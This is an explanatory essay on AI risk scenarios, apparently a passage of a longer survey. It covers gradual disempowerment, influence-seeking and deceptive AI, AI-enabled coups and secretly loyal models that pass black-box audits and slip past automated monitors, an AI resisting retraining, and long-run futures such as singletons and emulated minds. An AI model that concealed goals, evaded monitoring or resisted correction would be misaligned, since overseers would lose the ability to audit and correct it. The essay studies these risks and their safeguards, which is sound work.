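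A few optimists reject premise 6 because they expect all sufficiently intelligent minds to arrive at good values. Carlsmith's counterexample is a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. He accepted that sharing power with AI systems might one day be right, but he wanted people to choose it knowingly.

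Carlsmith also had doubts about the exercise because multiplying many probabilities can introduce errors, most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. His table is most useful for showing where people disagree. If one person puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, they can use it to find out which premise divides them.

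### Failure without a seizure

Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that seek power. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two scenarios in *What failure looks like* (2019), and only the second includes such systems.

Machine learning is better at raising a number, such as profits, reported satisfaction or crimes solved, than at serving aims that nobody can measure well, such as keeping people safe or helping them understand what is happening. In the first story, as AI takes over more decisions, the numbers keep improving while the things they were meant to measure get worse, and people gradually lose the ability to tell the difference. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes Christiano's phrase for this, a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

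In the second story, training happens to produce systems that try to expand their influence, because influence helps them score well. They do useful work for as long as it benefits them. Then a shock such as a war or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail, the failures spread to others, and people find that they can no longer run the economy without these systems. The loss of control is sudden, but it requires no master plan and no single AI with a decisive strategic advantage.

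Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, sees the danger in how AI systems interact rather than in the systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues quote the "production web" that he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in 2023. In this scenario, companies automate their decisions to work faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the automated companies supply and buy from one another in a closed loop. They no longer need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity would gradually give up control in a way that ended in extinction. He expected pollution, depleted resources or war to cause the deaths, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. These are personal estimates,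 not based on a calculation like Carlsmith's.

Critch and Carlsmith disagree about how much alignment would achieve. In Critch's production web, every AI may do exactly what its company asks, so aligning each system separately would not prevent the outcome. Carlsmith said he would feel substantially better if developers could reliably make one system do what its designers intend. People could then ask trustworthy AI advisers where the economy was heading and how to change course. Under gradual disempowerment, however, they might be unable to act on the advice.

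### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. People achieve some of this deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest happens because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Nobody knows how much depends on this second kind of influence, because no society has ever been without it.

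People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of that income. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not. Employers and students stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the change. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early signs would be reassuring.

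The outcome could be mild or severe. Under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but have less and less influence over the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford to live. Owning shares might not protect them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost its position to entrepreneurs.

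Culture has a similar safeguard, since ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an idea could spread without doing anyone any good. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in later models' training data. Models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

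States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and rulers have to allow for soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues follow historians who trace public education and voting rights partly to states' need for their citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue have less of this need and can give the public less attention. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated its offices and security forces would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain them.

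Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to make up for the failure of another moves the problem to the second system. If the state paid people who lost their wages, for example, citizens would come to depend on the state for income just as the state stopped depending on them for tax revenue. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

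They propose tracking how much influence humans still have, for example by measuring AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human approval for critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving citizens AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to work only for a while, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the profit lost by following it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

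### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of AI gradually taking power treat people as spectators. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows or reverses a change. English textile workers resisted new machines by breaking them in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations.

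Jedlička expects conflict, possibly violent, between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI so differently. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, and this break could come before the technology does. People who expect disempowerment might then act to prevent it, making the prediction false.

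Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument have several answers. They never described disempowerment as inevitable, and most of their remedies would need the kind of public pressure that Jedlička expects. The machine-breakers also lost, and Jedlička himself says their direct impact was often short-lived. Automation would weaken both strikes, which work because employers need workers, and revolts, which often succeed because soldiers change sides. Differences between countries may not help either, since countries that hold back could become weaker than those that do not, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

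A backlash could therefore change laws and slow adoption if it came while companies still needed most of their staff, but it might achieve little ten years later. Kulveit and colleagues do not say how long people would keep enough leverage, and Jedlička does not say what would make a protest movement strong enough to win. He concedes that the gradual path could continue for a long time before an uprising interrupted it, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He argues convincingly against a smooth decline, but gives less reason to rule out the same outcome after decades of conflict.

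### What each account still has to explain

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) requires anyone who gives an account of this kind to explain how the harm starts, how it spreads, why the barriers against it fail, and why nobody could ever undo the result. Evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the next. For example, a failure that shut down banks across a continent would be a disaster, but it would be no reason to think that humanity could not recover.

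Writers often conflate three outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of influence by people who may be alive and prosperous. An argument for one does not establish the others. To argue that everyone would die, for instance, one must explain why scattered populations could not survive.

Their accounting shows how gradual disempowerment can drop out of an estimate:

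P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent and Q is 90 percent, the first term is 2 percent. Someone who used only this term would be implicitly assuming that people cannot permanently lose control unless a catastrophe comes first.

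Sienicki and Sienicki therefore apply a separate test to gradual disempowerment. People who hand decisions to AI may keep the right and the practical means to take them back, so the argument has to show when those means would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence better than they explain why the loss would be permanent. A country could in theory keep trained staff, independent backup systems and the legal power to replace an AI, and it is hard to say in advance when that would stop being realistic. Bostrom's account explains permanence more easily, because an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could obviously keep its power, but it requires a long run of human failures before the AI gains that advantage.

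### How the accounts differ

| Account | Speed | AI systems involved | Is deception needed? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Fast enough to leave rivals behind | One | Yes, until the AI is strong enough to act openly | Aligning the AI before it improves itself, or rivals that keep up |
| Carlsmith | Fast or slow, by 2070 | One or many | No, though it makes the failure likelier | Affordable alignment, or an effective response to early accidents |
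| Christiano, first story | Slow | Many | No | Better ways to judge what numbers miss |
| Christiano, second story | Slow, then a sudden breakdown | Many | Partly: systems behave well while it pays | Finding influence-seeking systems early and keeping ways to manage without them |
| Critch | Years or decades | Many automated companies | No | Regulation and agreements that cover whole industries |
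| Kulveit and colleagues | Slow | Many, throughout society | No | Institutions that still answer to people, protected by international agreement |

How much a safety test could reduce the danger depends partly on whether a takeover relies on deception. If Bostrom is right, a test that reliably exposed an AI's goals would remove most of the danger. The same test would do little about the production web, where the goals are ordinary commercial ones and nobody hides them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. It concludes that much of the work to manage this risk would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

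A slow handover of the economy could also help a misaligned AI seize power suddenly, because, as Carlsmith noted, it would find it easier to use factories and power grids that already run without people. Kulveit and colleagues leave that possibility aside to show that the handover is dangerous by itself.

Measures that protect against one danger can increase another. Putting all advanced AI under a single well-guarded government project would reduce the pressure to race and make a deceptive system easier to watch. But it would also give that government the independence from its citizens that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Spreading the technology among many companies would make it harder for any one system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but would add to the competition that drives Critch's production web.

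## Reasoned arguments: how a few people could use AI to take power

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to issue instructions and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, and his deputy also refused, before a third official complied. Dictators also rely on supporters to stay in power, and those supporters can desert them.

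Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will slowly stop needing their citizens. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the same change could let one person seize power quickly. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can do a soldier's job. They estimate that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of such an AI. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do a month of human thinking in a day. Someone who controlled that workforce could seize power without the help of people who might have refused to take part.

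They describe three mechanisms: AI that openly obeys an office holder, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

### AI that obeys the person in office

In one of Forethought's examples, a country in a standoff with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants them to follow his orders. The supplier is in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

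Armies might accept this risk because they fear falling behind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI should replace human operators, and that refusing it would look irresponsible. It also asks whether an AI in charge of dangerous weapons could be allowed to disobey orders, as a human can.

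A plotter would not need the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with tiny forces. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other troops may stand aside because they fear bloodshed or believe the plotters have already won. But coups have been rare in mature democracies, so these cases are weaker evidence of how easily one would fall.

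A head of state could also start with the civil service, replacing officials with AI that puts his instructions first. This would resemble democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela and Hungary. Staffing the electoral commission with loyal AI would be especially useful to him. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that whoever controls AI law enforcement could choose which laws to enforce, and that the company that built the AI might have this control instead of the government.

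Forethought says military AI should refuse illegal orders, and no individual should command enough of it to stage a coup. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of weapons, so a general would still have to go through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could require several people to approve an order before acting on it, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Both arrangements would make the commander depend on other people again, but the army would lose some of the speed for which it bought the robots, and a rival might not accept the same delay.

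### AI with a hidden loyalty

Opponents could at least fight a public demand for loyal robots. An executive at an AI company might be able to avoid that fight by making AI systems secretly loyal to him. First he replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He then orders them to build the secret loyalty into the next generation, which does the same to its successors. These systems behave perfectly in every test. Defence contractors use them to design weapons because they are the best available, and the weapons inherit the loyalty. Unlike a human spy, a single compromised model can supply an entire workforce.

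Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that they classify such models by what activates the loyalty and how the model then acts. The loyalty may respond only to a fixed trigger or to the model's own reading of a situation, and the model may then take one preset action or choose what to do. The executive's plan needs a model that judges for itself both when to act and what to do.

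Researchers can already train secret loyalties into a model that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's outputs. Kwon and colleagues also mention a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this falls far short of plotting on that person's behalf.

In 2025 Forethought expected that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing, because it would take so much technical labour. AI now does much more of that labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes more than 90 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the share of the company's AI research and development led by AI rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.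 Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues worry about misaligned AI, but a dishonest executive could exploit the same lack of human attention. The executive would still have to get past the automated monitors and the senior staff who approve major decisions. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) considers company leaders unusually well placed to do this, since they can bypass monitoring and would be among the last people AI replaced.

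The main safeguard is an audit by outsiders who can examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Forethought cites an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective, and the team with only black-box access did not find it. Kwon and colleagues argue that a secret loyalty, unlike ordinary misalignment, gives defenders a specific beneficiary to look for. An army can also buy from several suppliers, but this helps only if the suppliers use AI from different developers, because otherwise one compromised model could still reach every weapon.

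### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Someone with far better AI than everyone else might not need loyal systems inside the army or government to take power. Access to the best AI could narrow if rising costs or a government merger left fewer leading projects. It could also narrow within a project if employees lost access, either because the model had become too dangerous to share or because AI had taken their jobs, while the chief executive insisted on having an unrestricted version.

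The danger depends on how large an advantage a lead gives. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research as three recent years did. If so, a rival four months behind would trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers.

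Forethought describes several ways to use such a workforce. A small group could hack into military robots, disable some and take over the rest. This would be easier if one AI had designed most of the robots and repeated its mistakes across them. The group could also secretly develop and manufacture its own weapons. Or it could attempt a more traditional coup with much better advice, for example by using officers' own communication channels to persuade them that resistance was hopeless.

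The historical comparison is Britain, which turned its lead in the industrial revolution into military conquests. But British industry consisted of thousands of firms, and many people operated its machines, whereas an industry run by AI could have one owner and no workers.

As safeguards, Forethought recommends logging how AI is used inside companies and sharing strong capabilities with employees, auditors and more than one branch of government. It also recommends that developers use the best hacking systems to repair critical networks before giving others access to those systems. Chan and colleagues would also give citizens' groups AI that could help them detect and contest the state's unlawful uses of AI.

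### Power through wealth and weapons

Power could also become concentrated before anyone plans a coup. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the income that workers lose to AI to go mostly to the owners of land and capital. Everyone else would then find it harder and harder to catch up by working. A company or country with an early lead could buy scarce minerals, file huge numbers of patents or build solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear.

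They use a toy model to show how a small lead could grow. Let the size of an economy at time t be e^(t^n), and let the leader be on the same curve but c periods ahead. The leader's economy is then larger than the follower's by this factor:

R(t) = e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

If n is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at e^c. If n is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and so does the ratio. With n = 2 and c = 1, the leader is about 2.7 times as large as the follower at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and 148 times at t = 2, although the follower is always one period behind. The model assumes that growth keeps accelerating and that the follower never copies from the leader. If either assumption fails, the gap could close or stop widening.

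Fast industrial growth could also make it possible to build a new army. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Such a force might therefore be easy to hide, but building it would still require manufacturing billions of drones.

"Concentration of power" can refer to outcomes that call for different responses.

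| Outcome | Who gains power over whom | What it takes | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup | A person or small group over a state | Enough force, and nobody willing or able to intervene | Divided command, and soldiers or AI that refuse |
| One company's dominance | Its owners and executives over an economy | A lasting technical lead, possibly without breaking any law | Competitors, taxes or a forced break-up |
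| One country's dominance | A government over other states | A lead that other countries cannot match or steal | Rival powers, alliances and the spread of technology |

One of these outcomes can lead to another. Forethought imagines a company that automates its own staff, builds huge numbers of factories and robots, and uses drones against officials when the government tries to break it up. Competition law might not prevent this in time, because complex cases take years and US law allows monopolies that have not behaved anti-competitively.

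A country could dominate others and remain democratic at home, but Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who expected this might attack first. If the country's lead gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a coup there could put one person in charge of much of the world.

### The problem with perfect obedience

Suppose that developers solve alignment, meaning that an AI always does what its operator intends. It has no hidden goals and lets people correct it or switch it off. Neither Bostrom's takeover scenario nor Carlsmith's could begin with this AI. But suppose its operator is a president who has just lost an election, and he tells it to plan the arrest of the winners and direct the robots that will carry out the plan. A human chief of staff might resign rather than follow these orders, but the AI would follow them.

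The obvious remedy is to train AI to refuse illegal orders, but the AI would need judgement to recognise them. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the highest court may each accuse the other of breaking the law, and the AI may know only what the president's staff have told it. The staff could give it false news or, as Forethought suggests, use other AI to search for a legal argument that it will accept.

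If the AI still refuses, the president can order engineers to retrain it. If the AI lets the engineers do this, its refusal lasts only until they finish. Resisting would protect the constitution in this case, but people who worry about AI takeover do not want an AI that resists correction whenever it thinks its operators are wrong.

A partial solution would be an AI that refuses to help but never resists correction, combined with a rule that several independent people must approve any retraining. The president would then need those people's cooperation, much as he once needed his soldiers'. The rule would have to be in force before the crisis, and somebody other than the president would have to control the computers.

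The two dangers can also occur together, because a plotter might rely on an AI that only appeared loyal. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong summary of the Forethought report, argues that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI to use force and could not easily use people to control it. Audits for hidden goals therefore help against both dangers.

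### One project or several

The conflict is harder to avoid when governments consider merging the leading AI projects. A merger would ease the pressure to race, and even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of a single project, accepts that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers. A merger might also give Western countries a longer lead over China. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a longer lead would let the United States slow down later. But China might speed up in response, which would use up some of the time gained.

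But a single project would leave no outsiders with enough expertise to audit its systems, and the army would depend on one supplier. Whoever ran the project would be better placed to stage a coup than any company executive is now. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee holds this kind of power. Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear which choice is better, but they tentatively oppose centralising because of the risk of concentrated power. They would rather work on making either arrangement safer.

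Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests a compromise in which a coalition of democratic countries runs the first project to develop AGI. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, and the arrangement would expire after a set time. Members would need a way to enforce the expiry date against a project that by then had the world's most powerful AI.

Slowing AI down poses a similar problem. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to control the pace of automated AI research, but warn that if this power is badly designed, a government could use it to hold back every company except its favourite. Spreading the technology widely is also risky because it makes AI harder to monitor. Sienicki and Sienicki regard neither concentration nor wide access as automatically safe.

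### Would anyone get away with it?

Physical power takes time to build. Factories need materials and supply chains, and leading AI models still control robots poorly, as the simulated laundry test showed. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but only after considerable technical progress. For now, these limits are a strong objection to the scenario of a secret robot army. They are a weaker objection to one in which a president takes over robots that the army already owns, and almost no objection to one in which he uses AI advisers to dismantle the checks on his power by legal means.

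Rivals may be close enough to prevent any one group from pulling ahead. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download were four months behind the best closed ones. The number of organisations training near-leading models has also grown, and thieves might steal a model and spread it. Four months is a short gap at the present rate of progress, but in the fast case Davidson considered, it would be equivalent to three years at that rate. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect an early advantage to compound once AI helps build its successors.

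Several other objections also depend on the gap between developers staying small. Outside auditors can find a hidden loyalty more easily if they have AI nearly as good as the developer's, and defenders can repair networks in time only if their systems can find the same flaws as the attacker's. If one developer pulled far ahead, these protections would all weaken. A president with openly loyal robots needs no technical lead, because three equally advanced companies could each sell him robots that obey him. Competition between companies therefore does much more to prevent a coup that relies on exclusive access to advanced AI than one that relies on openly loyal robots.

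Leaks and whistleblowers can protect against a coup whatever the size of the lead over rivals, provided that enough people know what is happening. AI companies employ thousands of researchers today, but a plot becomes easier to hide as AI takes over their work. Few outsiders would know what to look for, since current reporting rules, according to Chan and colleagues, do not adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research. AI that refuses illegal orders can also protect against a coup whatever the size of the lead, but this depends on who can retrain it.

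Someone who used AI to take power might not keep it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that a ruler who governs through AI may lose control to it without any dramatic coup, because the AI controls which reports reach him. It gives the example of an automated system that demanded money from welfare recipients and made its decisions almost impossible to contest, so ministers continued a disastrous policy for longer than human officials would have let them. A dictator with no human staff would have the same weakness. He might still be hard to remove, however. In the past, rulers were often brought down by their closest allies, and Forethought expects a successful plotter to replace even those allies with AI.

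## Reasoned arguments: the long-run future of intelligence

A regime that had replaced its human supporters with AI might last far longer than any government in history. Several authors have tried to reason about spans of thousands to billions of years. Some describe the worlds that could follow superintelligence, while others use economics or engineering to work out what would keep such a world stable or change it.

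### The Omega team

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) opens with a short story in which the Omegas, a secret team inside a technology company, build Prometheus, an AI whose strongest skill is programming other AI systems. They switch it on at nine on a Friday morning. It redesigns itself within an hour, and by early afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded the team's expectations. That night it starts doing small online jobs under thousands of invented names. The team's money doubles every eight hours until Prometheus earns about $1 million a day, the most the Omegas think they can take without attracting attention.

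They fear that Prometheus will escape, so they keep it off the internet and avoid selling anything that could carry a hidden program. They make animated films instead of computer games, which need full access to the customer's machine. Within three months the films bring in more than $100 million a day.

The Omegas then take over the world without an army. Companies they secretly own sell Prometheus's inventions and spend much of the profit on local jobs and services. The Omegas' free news channels win viewers' trust with excellent reporting, then start promoting seven policies, five of which weaken governments. Candidates chosen by Prometheus win one election after another. Eventually an alliance of Omega companies has a bigger budget than all governments combined, and most voters believe their lives are improving. This part of the story also appears in Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*.

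The story requires one team to stay far ahead of its rivals for years without a leak, which looks unlikely while the leading developers are so closely matched. The route to power is more plausible, because companies and political parties already use most of these methods, though less skilfully.

Tegmark ends the story before revealing what the Omegas want, and later describes several possible endings. The Omegas might hand power to Prometheus, which could rule openly or hide. They might instead keep Prometheus captive, or have it destroy modern technology and then itself. So even if we knew who won the struggle for power, we could predict little about the world that followed.

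### Twelve outcomes

These endings are among twelve outcomes that Tegmark imagined for the next 10,000 years.

| Outcome | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans exist? | Who is in control? | Are humans content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | Many AIs, which respect everyone's property rights | Many are, but nothing protects the others from poverty or violence |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | One AI, which rules openly and aims at human happiness | Mostly, though some find life pointless |
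| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans, who have abolished property and receive a guaranteed income | Mostly |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Humans, but an AI stops them from building another superintelligence | It depends on how they treat one another |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | A hidden AI, which lets humans feel in control | Mostly, though the AI allows some suffering in order to stay hidden |
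| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | The people who hold the AI captive | It depends on those people |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AI, which has killed everyone | Nobody is left |
| Descendants | Yes | No, they die out gradually | AI, which people see as their children | The last generations are |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | One AI, which keeps humans as a curiosity | No |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state with no single dictator | Most do not know what they are missing |
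| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans, with early medieval technology | Mixed: life is simple but lacks modern medicine |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody | Nobody is left |

Several of these worlds could turn into others. The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, which never explains why such an advanced society has no superintelligence. Its citizens connect their brains to a shared computer network, and Tegmark sees nothing to stop them from improving the network until it becomes superintelligent. A gatekeeper would prevent this, but it might also block technologies that people need. In the libertarian utopia, the machines want nothing from humans except land, and they could gradually persuade people to sell it.

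In Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, the confined AI might escape, or its owners might misuse it. Even if the first owners have good intentions, their successors a few generations later might not. Tegmark considers good government over such periods an unsolved problem. A single leader can act quickly but may become corrupt. A system too closed to outside influence cannot learn. A good society can turn into a terrible one if its goals change too much, but it has to change them enough to adapt to new technology.

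Over billions of years, the conqueror and descendant outcomes differ only in how the last humans are treated, though people tend to feel very differently about the two. The robot children might also be pretending to share their parents' values until the parents are gone. Tegmark thinks the worst outcome would be a universe full of AI without consciousness, because nobody would be there to experience anything.

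### What his readers wanted

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 people who responded to questions based on the book. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into space and which of the twelve outcomes they preferred. Tegmark found no consensus among the friends and colleagues he had discussed the outcomes with. Even people who liked a particular outcome were usually bothered by some part of it.

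The survey shows only what its respondents preferred. They chose to take part, and the survey accompanied a book about superintelligence, so the large number of answers does not make the respondents representative of the public. The names of the outcomes could also have influenced the answers, since "zookeeper" sounds unappealing. An outcome's popularity is very weak evidence of how likely it is.

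A national sample is a better guide to public opinion than a survey of readers. The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the reader survey, reported in 2025 that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI. But the institute campaigns on this issue, and a question about regulation is much easier to answer than one about the next 10,000 years.

### One decision-maker or endless competition

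Some of the twelve worlds have a single ruler, and others have many competing powers. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the first arrangement a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land. A democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligent AI could be a singleton. An AI project with a decisive strategic advantage could become one by force, but countries could also create one by agreement.

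Bostrom thought that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It could solve problems that independent powers cannot, such as an arms race that every country wants to stop but none dares to leave. The danger is that if it goes wrong, nobody outside it can correct it.

Bostrom described the danger of having no singleton in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People value play, art, humour and friendship. We evolved the capacity for them because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, for example as signs of health and intelligence. Digital minds might be able to prove their abilities with less time and effort. Those that spent all their time working could then earn more and make more copies of themselves than those that stopped to enjoy life. After many rounds of copying, nearly all minds would be the kind that only works, even if none of them had wanted this.

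Consciousness could disappear in a similar way. Suppose digital minds can buy specialised programs for planning, memory or language that work better than their own faculties. Each purchase makes a mind more competitive, but eventually the economy might consist of programs trading with one another, with no complete mind left to experience anything. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such a society to a Disneyland without children, because nobody would be there to enjoy what it produced.

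He concluded that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, for instance by taxing the most ruthless competitors and subsidising worthwhile but unprofitable activities. It would have to act before those competitors grew too strong to control or any of them settled in space beyond its reach.

The argument assumes that the things people value will always be a disadvantage in competition. A mind that loved music could compete as hard as its rivals and enjoy music once it had secured enough resources. It would lose out only if the competition never ended or if years of competing changed what it wanted. Nobody knows whether consciousness is a necessary part of some kinds of thinking or an extra that uses up resources, but if it is necessary, competition would preserve it.

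Bostrom also thought that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. According to LessWrong, two of his reasons were that life and human society have become organised on ever larger scales, and that technologies such as worldwide communication make a single authority easier to establish. The trend towards larger scales is weak evidence, since many empires have broken up and no state has ever governed the whole world. Tegmark thinks superintelligence will probably allow coordination on larger scales, but he is unsure whether that will mean more central control or more individual freedom.

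### A world of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson examined a competitive future in much more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). His one big assumption was that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer before anyone built human-level AI by other means. He called the copies "ems", short for emulations. He then used standard economics, physics and social science to predict what a world full of ems would be like, without recommending such a world.

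One result is that wages fall almost to the cost of staying alive. Suppose that running an em costs $1 an hour and its work earns $20. People will keep making copies to earn the difference, and the growing supply of workers will push the wage down to just above $1, where copying is no longer profitable. Training a human worker takes about twenty years, which limits how fast the supply can grow, but copying a trained em takes very little time. Employers would also copy only the best workers, so Hanson expected most ems to descend from a thousand people or fewer. Ordinary people could not live on these wages, so they would have to retire on their investments, and anyone without investments would depend on others.

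Hanson also concluded that the economy might double every month. At present, factories can make machines but not workers, so a shortage of workers limits growth. In an em economy, factories make the computers that the workers run on. Growth then depends mainly on how quickly factories can produce everything needed to build more factories.

He supported this with a pattern from history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and about 67 times faster in the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

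An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year and 17 million-fold in two. Hanson therefore expected the em era to last only a year or two before something replaced it. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so that period would feel like a thousand years or more to the ems.

The economist Bryan Caplan considered monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. Two past transitions are very little evidence for predicting a third, and mines, power stations and building sites might limit growth long before it reached this rate. Caplan also argued that owners would copy the most docile people they could find, so ems would behave more like robots than like Hanson's hardworking professionals. Hanson rejected both of Caplan's criticisms.

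Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, praised the book for bringing social science to the subject but pointed out that other authors could reach different conclusions about the same world. The wage result, for example, depends both on cheap copying and on governments and groups of ems failing to limit the number of copies. If they did limit it, standard economics would predict higher wages.

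The most serious problem is the starting assumption that copied brains will arrive before AI designed from scratch. Tegmark reported in 2017 that most AI researchers expected copied brains to be harder to build, just as mechanical birds were harder to build than aeroplanes. Events since then support them, since companies now sell AI agents that do skilled work but nobody can run a copy of a human brain.

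Hanson's reasoning about wages still applies to these agents, because it depends on how cheap workers are to copy, not on where their minds came from. His predictions about how ems would live and organise themselves apply less well, since he based them on research into humans.

### Could someone make their values permanent?

A singleton might stop the changes that competition would keep causing. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper does not claim that anyone would do this, and it assumes that developers could build AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given.

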